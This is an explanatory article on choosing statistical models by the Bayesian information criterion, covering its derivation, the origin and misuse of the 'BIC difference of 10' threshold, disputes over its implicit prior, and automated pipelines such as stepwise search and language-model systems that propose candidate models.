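# Automated model selection with BIC and the risks of a fixed threshold

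## Models, likelihood and information criteria

Model selection means choosing one statistical model from several candidates, given a set of data. Analysts do this when they decide which variables belong in a regression, how many past values a forecast should use, or how many groups make up a population. Software now does much of this work, and can fit hundreds of models in minutes, score each one and report the best. The score is often the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which favors models that fit the data well and penalizes each parameter they estimate. The software may be a conventional pipeline with a fixed search rule, or an agent, meaning a language-model system that writes and runs analysis code and decides its next step from the results. Either way, the user usually sees the best-scoring model and its margin over the alternatives, and many users call the evidence strong when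 the margin reaches 10.

### Models and likelihood

A parametric model is a family of probability distributions with a fixed number of unknown parameters, and each setting of the parameters gives one distribution. *Model Selection Techniques* (Ding, Tarokh and Yang, 2018) defines a model as a set of probability densities and calls the number of free parameters its dimension. A pipeline's candidate set is all the models it fits and compares, including any it does not report.

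Suppose an analyst has 100 observations of an outcome and knows the variance of the measurement noise. Under the constant-only model, which has one parameter, every observation equals the same unknown constant plus independent, normally distributed noise. The predictor model adds a slope times a measured variable x, so it has two parameters.

The likelihood of a parameter setting is the probability, or probability density, that it gives to the observed data. Maximum likelihood estimation searches for the setting with the highest likelihood, and that highest value is the model's maximised likelihood, written L below. Statisticians work with its natural logarithm because a sum of 100 logarithms is easier to handle than a product of 100 densities. With normal noise of known variance, maximising the likelihood reduces to least squares, because −2 ln L equals a constant, the same for both models,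 plus the residual sum of squares divided by the noise variance. The residual sum of squares is the sum of the squared gaps between the observations and the model's fitted values.

Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the residual sum of squares is 108 for the constant-only model and 99 for the predictor model. The likelihood-ratio statistic, which is twice the difference in maximised log likelihood, is then 9. This means the maximised likelihood is about 90 times higher for the predictor model, and its estimated slope is three standard errors from zero. These figures favour the predictor, but even an unrelated x would have produced part of the 9.

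### Why the larger model always fits at least as well

Two models are nested when the smaller is a special case of the larger, with some parameters fixed. The constant-only model is the predictor model with the slope fixed at zero. The larger of two nested models always fits at least as well as the smaller. When the software maximises the likelihood of the predictor model, it searches over every pair of constant and slope, including those with a slope of zero, so it can always match the best constant-only fit. It does better unless the best slope is exactly zero. MIT's *The Bayes Information Criterion (BIC)* (2015), a set of course notes, gives the same argument for nested models of any size, stating that the maximum over the larger model is at least as large "because of the inclusion".

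Adding a predictor x that has no relation to the outcome still improves the fit on average, because the fitted slope picks up chance correlation in the noise. In this example, the likelihood-ratio statistic for such a predictor averages 1. As the MIT notes show, a polynomial of degree n − 1 passes exactly through any n points with distinct x values, so a polynomial of degree 99 would fit all 100 observations with no error and would describe mostly noise. *Estimating the Dimension of a Model* (Schwarz, 1978), the paper that introduced BIC, starts from the problem that maximum likelihood "invariably leads to choosing the highest possible dimension". A rule for choosing among nested models therefore has to penalize parameters, or it will always pick the largest model.

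This guarantee does not hold for non-nested models. A model that predicts crop yield from rainfall and one that predicts it from temperature are non-nested, because neither is a special case of the other, and either could fit better. Automated tools favour AIC and BIC, defined below, partly because they can compare non-nested models, which the classical likelihood-ratio test cannot.

### Overfitting and held-out data

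A model overfits when it fits the noise in its sample so closely that it predicts new observations worse than a simpler model would. Ding and colleagues showed this by simulating time series in which each value depended on the previous three, then fitting models that used one to 15 previous values, at sample sizes from 100 to 3,000. Averaged over 50 repetitions, the error on the fitting data fell with every added term, while the error on fresh data was lowest at three terms and rose after that. When they simulated data that depended on the previous ten values instead, the ten-term model predicted best with 2,000 or 3,000 observations but not with 100 or 500. In the smaller samples, the error from estimating so many parameters outweighed the benefit of including the right terms, so even a correct model can overfit.

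The direct remedy is to evaluate the model on held-out data, which play no part in the fitting. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, traces the idea to a 1931 study by Larson, who pointed out that people ordinarily use a regression equation on data other than those that produced it. Statisticians call the gap between a model's error on its own data and its error on new data "optimism". This gap matters even more when the analyst is choosing among models. Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, identify the main difficulty as using the same data both to train the candidates and to choose between them.

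Cross-validation gets around this without permanently setting aside a large share of the data. The usual version splits the observations at random into, say, ten equal parts. The software fits each candidate on nine parts, measures its error on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been the test set. It then picks the candidate with the lowest average error and refits it on all the data. The method needs only a way to fit and a way to measure error, not a likelihood, but it requires ten fits per candidate where an information criterion requires one. *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (2025) points out that each of the ten fits produces different estimates, so the average error describes a modelling strategy and not, as many users suppose, one particular fitted model.

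Random splits assume that observations are independent, which they are not in a time series. A common alternative is to predict each observation from earlier ones. Hermansen, Hjort and Kjesbu (2026), in *Recent advances in statistical methodology applied to the Hjort liver index*, did this with a record of cod liver quality from 1859 to 2012, predicting each year from 1900 onward one year ahead. Their model, which used the two previous years, had an average absolute error of 0.61, compared with 0.75 for an average of the three previous years.

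### AIC and BIC

An information criterion tries to do without the held-out sample. It takes the log maximised likelihood from the full dataset and subtracts a correction for the number of parameters. The two standard criteria are

AIC = −2 ln L + 2k

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n

where k is the number of parameters and n the number of observations. Lower is better for both.

Akaike's 1973 paper, which introduced AIC, set out to estimate how well a fitted model would predict new data. Its target is the expected log-likelihood, which is the log-likelihood of an independent sample from the same source under the fitted model, averaged over both the fitting sample and the new one. De Leeuw's (2011) commentary on the paper, *Information Theory and an Extension of the Maximum Likelihood Principle*, likens this to cross-validation and describes two biases that AIC corrects. Parameter estimates partly fit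 the noise in their own sample, so their log-likelihood on that sample is higher than that of the best possible parameter values, by about half a unit per parameter. For the same reason, their log-likelihood on new data is lower than that of the best values, by about another half unit per parameter. The maximised log-likelihood is therefore too high by about one unit per parameter. Akaike subtracted the number of parameters, k, and multiplied the result by −2, which Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, say was for "historical reasons". The correction holds when the sample is large and the model approximates the truth reasonably well.

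Schwarz wanted the model that is most probable given the data. He gave each candidate a prior probability and its parameters a prior distribution, then looked for the candidate with the highest probability given the data. That probability depends on the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior distribution of the parameters, whereas L uses only their best-fitting values. The averaging penalises extra parameters. Ding and colleagues explain that, with n observations, only parameter values within about 1/√n of the best estimate still explain the data well, so each added parameter shrinks the average by a factor proportional to 1/√n and takes ½ ln n off its logarithm. Schwarz proved that the terms other than ln L and this penalty, including those from the prior, stay bounded as n grows, and he dropped them. Multiplying the remaining terms by −2 gives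 BIC. His proof covers independent observations from a broad class of distributions that includes the normal, and linear models within that class.

For the 100 observations, the arithmetic runs as follows.

| Model | Parameters | −2 ln L | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-only | 1 | 291.8 | 293.8 | 296.4 |
| With predictor | 2 | 282.8 | 286.8 | 292.0 |
| Difference | | 9.0 | 7.0 | 4.4 |

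Adding the predictor lowers −2 ln L by 9. AIC's penalty for the extra parameter is 2, which leaves a difference of 7. BIC's penalty is ln 100, about 4.6, which leaves a difference of about 4.4. By convention, a BIC difference is the rival model's BIC minus the preferred model's, so a positive value favours the preferred model. Both criteria favour the predictor model here, though the BIC difference is well below 10. BIC's penalty grows with sample size. If the same statistic of 9 had come from 10,000 observations, the penalty would have been 9.2 and BIC would have narrowly favoured the constant-only model, while the AIC difference would still have been 7.

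BIC penalizes each parameter more heavily than AIC when there are eight or more observations, so it tends to select smaller models. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, fits mixtures of normal distributions to data generated from a mixture of four. BIC selects four components and AIC selects five. The better criterion depends on whether the analyst wants to identify the true model or predict well.

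For both criteria, only differences between scores are meaningful, because the scores contain constants unrelated to model quality. Burnham and Anderson report seeing AIC values from −600 to 340,000. The sign convention varies. In Schwarz and the MIT notes, the criterion is the log-likelihood minus a penalty and the largest value is best, whereas in most current texts, such as *What is in the model?* (2025), the smallest is best. A script that minimises a score meant for maximising will return the worst candidate without an error message.

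### The five steps of an automated choice

AIC needed no computation beyond the model fit, and de Leeuw credits this for much of its quick success. Developers could add automatic model search to what he calls "instant science" packages, leaving users with fewer decisions to make. However, *Variable selection in linear mixed model meta-regression with suspected interaction effects* (2026) notes that information criteria only compare models, and that the search strategy used with them selects the variables. A complete automated choice has five steps.

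1. Propose: the software assembles the candidate set, either from a list that the user supplies or by a search such as forward selection, which adds one term at a time until the score stops improving. The set may contain no adequate model, or it may be so large that some candidate fits well by luck.
2. Fit: the software estimates each candidate's parameters by maximum likelihood. The optimiser can stop short of the maximum, or missing values can leave different candidates with different rows of data, which makes their likelihoods incomparable.
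3. Score: the software computes BIC or another criterion for each fit. A miscount of parameters or observations changes the penalty and can reverse the ranking.
4. Choose: the software takes the lowest score, sometimes only if it leads by a set margin. A fixed margin makes no allowance for the number of candidates in the race, or for the possibility that all of them are wrong.
5. Report: the software returns the winner with its estimates and standard errors. Those figures usually treat the winner as if it had been the only model considered, a habit that, as Geyer, in *Stat 5421 Lecture Notes*, warns, seriously understates how much the results would vary from sample to sample.

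## What a BIC difference of 10 means

Pipelines that require a minimum BIC difference before selecting a model often set it at 10. A BIC difference approximates twice the natural logarithm of a Bayes factor, the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods, so a difference of 10 corresponds to a Bayes factor of e⁵, or about 148. This means the observed data are about 148 times as probable under the preferred model as under its rival, when each model's likelihood is averaged over its prior. The accuracy of this figure depends on the terms that BIC omits.

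### From the marginal likelihood to BIC

Write p(D|θ) for the likelihood of the data D at parameter values θ, and p(θ) for the prior density of those values. The marginal likelihood is the integral

p(D) = ∫ p(D|θ) p(θ) dθ

which rarely has an exact solution. Raftery (1995), in *Bayesian Model Selection in Social Research*, derived BIC from it with the Laplace method, which replaces a sharply peaked function with a normal curve of the same height and curvature. The derivation has four steps.

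1. Let g(θ) be the logarithm of p(D|θ)p(θ), and let θ* be the point where g is highest. Close to θ*, g(θ) is roughly g(θ*) − ½(θ − θ*)ᵀA(θ − θ*), where the matrix A holds the negative second derivatives of g at the peak. There is no first-derivative term because the slope at a peak is zero.
2. The exponential of that expression has the shape of a normal density, and its integral is known. This gives ln p(D) ≈ ln p(D|θ*) + ln p(θ*) + (k/2) ln 2π − ½ ln|A|, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.
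3. In a large sample θ* nearly coincides with the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂, and A is close to n times I. Here I is the Fisher information of one observation, a measure of how precisely a single observation pins down the parameters. Since A has k rows and columns, ln|A| is about k ln n + ln|I|. The approximation becomes ln p(D) ≈ ln L + ln p(θ̂) + (k/2) ln 2π − (k/2) ln n − ½ ln|I|.
4. Like Schwarz, Raftery keeps only ln L and −(k/2) ln n, the two terms that grow with n. Multiplying them by −2 gives BIC.

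BIC drops the log prior density at the estimate, (k/2) ln 2π, and −½ ln|I|. The resulting error does not vanish even with unlimited data, although it becomes small relative to the terms that BIC keeps. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, therefore call BIC a rough approximation whose implied Bayes factor is not correct even in very large samples.

The three terms cancel if the prior is normal, centred at θ̂ with covariance I⁻¹, so that it carries as much information as one average observation. Statisticians call this the unit-information prior. Its log density at θ̂ is −(k/2) ln 2π + ½ ln|I|, which cancels the other two dropped terms, and the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Nobody could hold this prior before seeing the data, since the data determine its centre. Kass and Raftery describe a more natural version for nested models, centred at the value that the smaller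 model fixes. The approximation is equally close for that version, provided the true value is not far from the fixed one.

The derivation assumes that the likelihood has a single peak that sharpens as data accumulate, which is not true of some models, such as mixtures. It also needs enough data. Kass and Raftery's rough feeling is that the Laplace method is worrying with fewer than five observations per parameter and works well in most familiar problems with more than 20. They add that BIC itself can be very poor when the two models differ by many parameters and the analyst's prior is far from the unit-information prior, and they cite an example in which the models differed by 115 parameters.

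### Where the 10 came from

Harold Jeffreys proposed comparing scientific theories by their Bayes factors in 1935. In 1961 he graded the factors in half-units of the base-10 logarithm, which put boundaries at about 3.2, 10 and 100. He called the evidence "strong" for factors between 10 and 100 and "decisive" for factors above 100.

Raftery started the "strong" grade of Jeffreys' scale at odds of 20 to 1, by analogy with the conventional 0.05 significance level, and replaced "decisive" with "very strong". Jeffreys' boundary of 100 corresponds to a BIC difference of 2 ln 100, or 9.2, which Raftery rounded up to 10 to be slightly more conservative. Kass and Raftery published the same cut points in the same year, with "not worth more than a bare mention" as the lowest grade.

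| BIC difference | Bayes factor | Probability of preferred model at even prior odds | Raftery's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 50 to 75% | Weak |
| 2 to 6 | 3 to 20 | 75 to 95% | Positive |
| 6 to 10 | 20 to 150 | 95 to 99% | Strong |
| Above 10 | Above 150 | Above 99% | Very strong |

Kass and Raftery describe such categories as a rough statement about standards of evidence, and they expect the standard to vary with the decision. They cite the forensic scientist Evett, who argued that forensic evidence alone should reach odds of at least 1,000 to 1 to settle a criminal trial, which would be a BIC difference of 13.8. *Approximate Bayes factors and accounting for model uncertainty in generalised linear models* (Raftery, 1996) gives a practical reason for using wider bands than Jeffreys did. When Raftery varied the prior over a reasonable range, the Bayes factor rarely crossed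 more than one boundary on his own scale but often crossed two on Jeffreys'.

### Converting 10 into probabilities and test statistics

The exponential of half the BIC difference gives an approximate Bayes factor. In the 100-observation example, the model with the predictor had a BIC better by 4.4, so its Bayes factor is about 9. The likelihood ratio was about 90, and the penalty for one parameter divides it by √n, which is 10 here.

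Converting a Bayes factor to a probability requires prior odds, because the posterior odds are the Bayes factor times the prior odds. If the two models were equally plausible beforehand, a BIC difference of 10 gives odds of 148 to 1 and a probability of 0.993 for the preferred model. If the preferred model started at odds of 1 to 1,000, the same difference gives odds of 0.148 to 1, which raises its probability from about 0.001 to about 0.13. Prior odds this low are common when software tries many predictors and few of them matter. These calculations assume that one of the two models is true.

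When two nested models differ by one parameter, the BIC difference in favour of the larger model is the likelihood-ratio statistic minus ln n. A lead of 10 therefore requires a statistic of 10 + ln n. At n = 100 that is 14.6, which puts the estimate 3.82 standard errors from zero and gives a p-value of about 0.00013. As n grows, the required statistic rises slowly and the effect size needed to reach it falls quickly. The last column of the table below, from Raftery's figures for linear regression, gives the share of the residual sum of squares that one added variable must remove.

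| Observations | Statistic needed | Standard errors from zero | p-value | Reduction in residual sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.6 | 3.82 | 0.00013 | 13.6% |
| 1,000 | 16.9 | 4.11 | 0.00004 | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 19.2 | 4.38 | 0.00001 | 0.19% |
| 100,000 | 21.5 | 4.64 | 0.000004 | 0.022% |

With 100,000 observations, the evidence for a variable is labelled "very strong" if the variable removes about one part in 4,500 of the unexplained variation. The label describes how sure one can be that the coefficient is not zero, not whether it is large enough to matter. Users of significance tests may be surprised that, at the same sample size, BIC favours leaving out a variable with a p-value of 0.001. That p-value corresponds to a statistic of 10.8, which is less than the penalty of ln n, about 11.5.

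### Why the smaller model rarely wins by 10

In a nested comparison, BIC can favour the smaller model by at most ln n for each omitted parameter, because the likelihood-ratio statistic cannot fall below zero. There is no such limit on the evidence for the larger model. With 100 observations and one omitted parameter, the limit is 4.6, a Bayes factor of 10, even if the estimated slope is exactly zero. For one omitted parameter, a lead of 10 requires more than 22,000 observations, and a lead of 6, the threshold for "strong" evidence, requires more than 400.

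These are best cases, since an irrelevant predictor improves the fit a little by chance. With 100,000 observations and a true slope of zero, the smaller model leads by more than 10 in only about 78% of samples. The maximum lead is larger when the smaller model omits more parameters. If it omits two, a lead of 10 is possible with as few as 149 observations.

A pipeline might keep a predictor when the larger model leads by at least 10, reject it when the smaller model leads by at least 10, and otherwise report no verdict. With 5,000 rows, such a pipeline can never reject a single predictor, however irrelevant. Many pipelines instead choose the smaller model whenever the larger one fails to lead by 10. That may be a sensible default, but the data may support the smaller model only weakly, or even favour the larger one by 9.

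### Other tens

Another common threshold of 10 is a Bayes factor of 10, where Jeffreys' "strong" category begins, which equals a BIC difference of 4.6. A script that applies the threshold to the wrong quantity requires odds of 10 to 1 instead of 148 to 1, or the reverse.

The other comes from Burnham and Anderson, who suggest that a model whose AIC is more than 10 above the best has "essentially no support". Models within 2 of the best keep substantial support, and those between 4 and 7 have considerably less. They note that these guidelines have counterparts in Raftery's scale, but the numbers are not interchangeable. If the larger of two models has one extra parameter and an AIC 10 lower, the likelihood-ratio statistic is 12 at any sample size. The BIC difference is then 7.4 with 100 observations and 2.8 with 10,000. With a million observations it is −1.8, so the smaller model has the lower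 BIC even though its AIC is 10 higher.

The 2, 6, 10 scale also applies to twice the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor, whereas Stata's *bayesstats ic* command by default reports the logarithm without doubling it. In the example in the command's manual, which prints the scale, the reported value is 7.08. Doubling it gives 14.16, so the manual correctly describes the evidence as very strong. A reader who looked up 7.08 on the scale without doubling it would call the evidence only strong.

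Published work mixes the scales as well. In *Lonely Little Red Dots*, Carranza-Escudero, Conselice and colleagues (2025) asked whether the light from each of 124 compact red objects observed by the James Webb Space Telescope required an active galactic nucleus, the bright region around a black hole that is drawing in matter. Citing Kass and Raftery, they counted a BIC difference above 3.2 as substantial evidence and one above 10 as very strong. The 10 is a boundary for BIC differences, but the 3.2 is a boundary for Bayes factors. A BIC difference of 3.2 corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 5, so their first cutoff was stricter than Jeffreys'. The simpler model, without the nucleus, had the lower BIC for 84 objects. The difference exceeded 3.2 for 72 of them and 10 for eight.

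The smaller model's lead in BIC cannot exceed the penalty for the larger model's extra parameters, and that limit matters more here than the slip. The model with a nucleus had three extra parameters, and n was the number of wavelength bands. Two of the three surveys list nine bands, so the penalty is 3 ln 9, or 6.6. The third lists 21, which makes it 9.1. Carranza-Escudero and colleagues report typical differences of about 6 in the first two surveys, for objects with a low fitted contribution from the nucleus, and about 9 where the longer-wavelength bands were available. These differences are therefore close to what the penalty alone would produce if adding a nucleus left the fit unchanged.

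Ronayne, Papovich and colleagues (2025), in *MEGA*, analysed eight objects of the same class and cited Raftery for the rule that a BIC difference above 10 is "strong" evidence, though in Raftery's table it is "very strong". They treated any difference of 10 or less as too close to decide, including a difference of 8, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 55. A difference of 8 passes Carranza-Escudero and colleagues' test for substantial evidence.

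### A simulation that checked the bands

The probabilities in Raftery's table come from the formula, and a simulation can test them by counting how often the preferred model is the true one. *Using Bonferroni, BIC and AIC to assess evidence for alternative biological pathways*, a 2013 paper in *BMC Medical Research Methodology*, did this for the Embryo-Uterus model. That model explains the outcome of fertility treatment through two components, the embryo and the uterus, and the candidate models differ in which component a covariate acts through. The simulation used sample sizes from 400 to 6,400 and grouped the results by the size of the observed difference. The table of these results averages over the simulated scenarios.

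| BIC difference | Raftery's expected range | Correct choices, lowest to highest across sample sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 50 to 75% | 59.3 to 64.9% |
| 2 to 6 | 75 to 95% | 82.3 to 87.1% |
| 6 to 10 | 95 to 99% | 96.2 to 97.9% |
| Above 10 | Above 99% | 99.2 to 100% |

Every figure falls inside its band, which supports the scale well under these conditions. The conditions were favourable, however, because the simulated data came from a model of the same kind as those being compared, and the choice was among a few pathways. The table also uses a single column for AIC and BIC differences, which are equal only when the competing models have the same number of parameters. The ln n terms then cancel, so the results show how well a likelihood ratio converts into a probability but do not test the penalty, which is the disputed part of BIC.

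### The dispute over the hidden prior

The user specifies no prior when computing BIC, but by the derivation above BIC behaves as if the user had chosen one. Gelman and Rubin (1995) criticized the consequences in *Avoiding Model Selection in Bayesian Social Research*, published alongside Raftery's article. In their example, 100,000 observations from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean have a sample mean of 0.01. That is 3.16 standard errors from zero, and the 95% interval, roughly 0.004 to 0.016, excludes zero. Yet the BIC difference is 10 − 11.5, or −1.5, which gives a probability of 0.68 that the mean is exactly zero. Gelman and Rubin attributed this to an implicit improper prior, with a point mass at zero and a uniform density over the whole real line. An improper prior does not integrate to 1, which leaves the Bayes factor undefined, so they concluded that BIC does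 not approximate any exact Bayesian answer.

That conclusion goes too far. Raftery (1996) gives the exact Bayes factor for this problem when the mean has a normal prior with its centre at zero and standard deviation φ. With a likelihood-ratio statistic of t²,

2 ln B = t² × nφ²/(1 + nφ²) − ln(1 + nφ²)

Setting φ to 1, the unit-information value, again gives −1.5, with a proper prior. Gelman and Rubin were right, however, that the prior determines the result. A standard deviation of 1 is 100 times the observed mean, so the prior puts most of its probability on values that the data rule out. With φ at 0.01, the Bayes factor is about 28 in favour of a non-zero mean. Kass and Raftery explain the general pattern, known as Bartlett's paradox, in which the Bayes factor increasingly favours the smaller model as an analyst widens the prior in the hope of being neutral.

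The same formula shows how much a BIC difference of exactly 10 in favour of a non-zero mean depends on the prior.

| Prior standard deviation φ | Bayes factor, n = 100 | Bayes factor, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27 | 1,470 |
| 0.5 | 220 | 297 |
| 1 (unit information) | 137 | 148 |
| 5 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 15 | 15 |

Every row favors the same model, but an analyst who expected effects of around 10 standard deviations should read the Bayes factor as 15 rather than 148. Raftery (1996) found the simple approximation poor at φ = 5, but its error changed the grade of evidence in only about a tenth of his numerical examples, and he recommended it "with caution as a rough guide".

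Weakliem (1999), in *A Critique of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection*, objected that BIC's implied prior need not match one that an observer would actually hold. The implied prior also changes with the distribution of the variables, which Weakliem considered unwarranted. For example, with a yes-or-no predictor and noise of variance 1, one observation carries information q(1 − q) about the difference between the two groups, where q is the share of "yes" answers. BIC's implied unit-information prior then has a standard deviation of 2 if the groups are equal in size, but about 10 if only 1% of the answers are "yes". BIC therefore behaves as if the analyst expected an effect five times larger because one group is rare. Weakliem concluded that BIC tends to favour excessively simple models in practice. Firth and Kuha (1999), in *Comments on "A Critique of the Bayesian Information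 Criterion for Model Selection"*, supported the critique and defended a role for significance tests.

Raftery defended the unit-information prior as a reasonable representation of the common situation in which the analyst has only a little prior information. Kass and Raftery similarly presented BIC as a reference procedure for reporting when priors are hard to set precisely. An example in Stata's manual shows how much such a procedure can miss. It models the fuel efficiency of 74 cars with a single unknown mean, once with a uniform prior from 10 to 30 and once with a normal prior centred at zero with variance 30. The two estimates of the mean are 21.3 and 21.0. The manual notes that AIC and BIC do not distinguish the models, yet the Bayes factor between them is about 1,200, entirely because of the priors.

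Gelman and Rubin had another objection, which applies whatever the choice of φ. They doubted that a coefficient in social science is ever exactly zero, and they thought that whether a simple model is adequate depends on its use. Their example was a table of 113,556 fathers and sons in 16 countries, which Raftery had used to recommend BIC. A significance test decisively rejected a model with one common pattern of social mobility, but its BIC was 36 lower than that of the model that fits every cell exactly. Gelman and Rubin accepted the common-pattern model for overall predictions because it captured 99.7% of the variation that the data could explain. To study how countries differ from that pattern, they would have chosen a more complicated model. Raftery replied in *Model Selection is Unavoidable in Social Research*.

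*A Comparison of Bayes Factor Approximation Methods Including Two New Methods* (Bollen, Ray and colleagues, 2012) proposes two variants of BIC meant to improve the approximation. One rescales the unit-information prior, and the other uses the information matrix, the source of one of the terms BIC drops. To test the prior directly, Kass and Raftery advise halving and doubling its spread and recomputing the Bayes factor. This needs no new fit because, to a close approximation, the factor changes only by the ratio of the new prior density to the old one at the estimate.

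## How automated pipelines propose, score and choose models

A BIC difference compares only the models that a pipeline fitted, so the result depends heavily on where those models came from. In some pipelines, the user lists the candidates in advance. Others build them during the search by adding and removing terms or by combining components under fixed rules. More recently, language models have also written candidates as computer code.

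### A fixed list scored in full

In the simplest pipeline, the user lists the candidates, and the software fits and scores every one before reporting the winner and its lead.

Some automated comparisons use a fixed list of models, which the user can read before seeing any result. Examples are the comparison of models with and without an active galactic nucleus, and AFINO, a program that looks for pulsations in solar flares by comparing a few models of each flare's power spectrum. But in regression, listing every model soon becomes impractical, because each predictor can be included or left out. Ten predictors give 1,024 models, and 20 give more than a million.

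A language model can also choose the candidate models. *A Multi-Agent Human-LLM Collaborative Framework for Closed-Loop Scientific Literature Summarization* (Jacobson, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes Elhuyar, a system that extracts data from scientific papers to answer a researcher's question. A language model reads the question and selects the smallest useful set of equations from a library. Ordinary numerical code fits them and computes R², the share of variation each equation explains, with no penalty for extra parameters. The language model then writes the answer. If the question is whether a relationship is linear or exponential, the system fits only those two curves and does not try one that levels off.

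### Stepwise search

Stepwise search examines a small part of a large candidate set. Forward selection, scored with BIC, runs as follows.

1. Fit the model with no predictors.
2. Fit every model that adds one predictor to the current model.
3. If the best of these has a lower BIC than the current model, make it the current model and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop and report the current model.

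Forward selection adds one predictor at a time. With 20 predictors, it fits at most 211 models, while fitting every possible subset would take about a million. But if two predictors improve the fit only when both are present, forward selection may never add either one. Backward elimination would keep both because it starts with all the predictors and removes one at a time, but it needs more observations than predictors.

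The stopping rule also sets an implicit significance threshold, because a predictor enters the model when its likelihood-ratio statistic exceeds ln n. For a single predictor tested in isolation, this threshold corresponds to a p-value of 0.032 with 100 observations and 0.0024 with 10,000.

Hyndman and Khandakar (2008), in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, describe a stepwise search for businesses and others that must forecast large numbers of time series. Their auto.arima function, in the R package *forecast*, uses a five-step procedure to choose among ARIMA models. An ARIMA model differences a series d times, each time replacing every value with its change since the previous one. It then predicts the differenced series from its last p values and last q forecast errors. Seasonal versions add the corresponding terms P, D and Q at a lag of one season.

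1. Choose d and D with statistical tests of whether the series needs differencing. This comes first because differencing changes the data, and likelihoods for different data are not comparable.
2. Fit four starting models, which for a non-seasonal series have (p, q) equal to (2, 2), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Keep the one with the best score.
3. Fit the neighbours of the current model, which change p or q or both by one, change the seasonal terms in the same way, or add or remove a constant.
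4. Move to a neighbour that scores better and repeat step 3.
5. Stop when no neighbour scores better.

By default, auto.arima lets p and q reach 5 and P and Q reach 2, which allows 324 combinations. The search usually fits a small fraction of them, and it can stop at a model that beats its neighbours but not some more distant candidate. The default score is AICc, a version of AIC corrected for small samples, but users can choose BIC instead. The changelog in CRAN's *forecast 9.0.2* lists an improved stepwise algorithm for auto.arima in version 8.5, so the same script could return a different model after an update.

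### Greedy search over a grammar of models

The Automatic Statistician builds candidate models by combining simple parts. *Structure Discovery in Nonparametric Regression through Compositional Kernel Search* (Duvenaud and Lloyd, 2013) introduced the system's search method for Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. Each Gaussian process has a kernel, a function that specifies how strongly the values at any two inputs vary together. The kernel determines whether the fitted curves are smooth, straight or repeating. Duvenaud and Lloyd called the choice of kernel "a black art" and set out to automate it.

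The grammar combines a few base kernels by addition and multiplication. For example, multiplying a periodic kernel by a linear one models a seasonal cycle whose amplitude changes over time. *Scaling up the Automatic Statistician* (2017) describes the search.

1. Fit a Gaussian process with each base kernel on each input variable, and keep the kernel with the best BIC.
2. Fit every kernel that adds a base kernel to the current one, multiplies the current one by a base kernel, or replaces one of its base kernels with another.
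3. Keep the best of these and repeat step 2.
4. Stop when BIC no longer improves, or after a fixed number of rounds.

Duvenaud and Lloyd used the marginal likelihood, approximated by BIC, as their search criterion. Here BIC counts only the kernel's own settings as parameters, such as the length of a cycle, because the Gaussian process likelihood already averages over all the functions the kernel allows.

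The greedy search keeps one kernel per round and never returns to a discarded one. Its output is easy to check against its rules because every candidate is a sum or product of known parts. People still had to design those parts, and the search cannot choose a model outside the grammar.

### Language models that write the candidates

*Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models* (Li, Fox and Goodman, 2024) removed the need for a grammar. Its system, BoxLM, used GPT-4 and repeated a cycle that statisticians call Box's loop.

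1. Propose: the language model receives the data, a description of them, the best programs so far and written feedback. It writes several new models as probabilistic programs, which are code that specifies a model and its priors.
2. Fit: standard software estimates each model's parameters.
3. Score: the software estimates how well each model predicts observations left out of the fit, or computes its marginal likelihood. BoxLM did not use BIC.
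4. Criticise: a second call to the language model compares the best programs' predictions with the data and writes advice for the next round.

The loop ran for two to four rounds with three to 12 proposals each, so a search covered six to 48 candidates. In one set of experiments, 22 to 30% of the programs failed before receiving a score. BoxLM matched programs written by human experts in nine of 12 comparisons.

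The labels on the data affected which models BoxLM proposed. On peregrine falcon counts simulated by Li and colleagues, it scored 49 points below the expert program in log predictive density with the labels visible, and only 6 points below without them. On the real counts, it used the labels to choose a logistic growth model, which cannot reproduce the population's early decline. Without labels it chose a polynomial. On simulated hospital mortality data, BoxLM did worse without the labels. It no longer treated the hospitals as related groups and fell 24 points behind the expert program. BoxLM also set some priors after seeing the data. For dugongs, or sea cows, it based the prior for maximum length on the observed lengths.

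Cognitive scientists then combined this kind of loop with BIC. Their models use parameters such as a learning rate to give the probability of each choice a participant makes in an experiment. Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues built a system called GeCCo (*Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models*, 2025). Xie, Jagadish and colleagues extended GeCCo with transcripts of participants reasoning aloud (*Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, 2026). Kwon, Seo and Lee built DisCo, which also checks the models' validity (*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, 2026).

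| | GeCCo | GeCCo with think-aloud | DisCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes | Three models per round for ten rounds | Models for one participant at a time, with or without transcripts | 200 models per run, four per prompt |
| Fits | Data from participants who are not in the prompt | Not stated | First half of each participant's trials |
| Scores | BIC on the data used for fitting | BIC on ten trials kept out of the prompt | BIC on the second half, with parameters fixed |
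| Feeds back | Code of the best model so far, and parameter names already used | Best model so far | Two high-scoring models from a pool |

Rmus and colleagues tested GeCCo in four domains. The best generated model had a lower average BIC per participant than the best published model in all four, by 12.6 in decision-making, 7.3 in learning, 4.9 in planning and 8.0 in memory. The planning difference was not statistically significant.

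In the decision-making result, the generated model's lead over the published one comes from BIC's penalty for extra parameters. Participants chose the better of two products from four expert ratings. The published model gives each rating a free weight, while the generated model calculates all four weights from the experts' stated accuracy and a single discount factor. The generated model is a special case of the published one with three fewer parameters, so it cannot fit better. With 96 choices per participant, the penalty for three parameters is 3 ln 96, or 13.7, slightly more than the whole lead of 12.6. By AIC the lead would be about 4.9. The search was still useful because it found a shorter description of the same behaviour.

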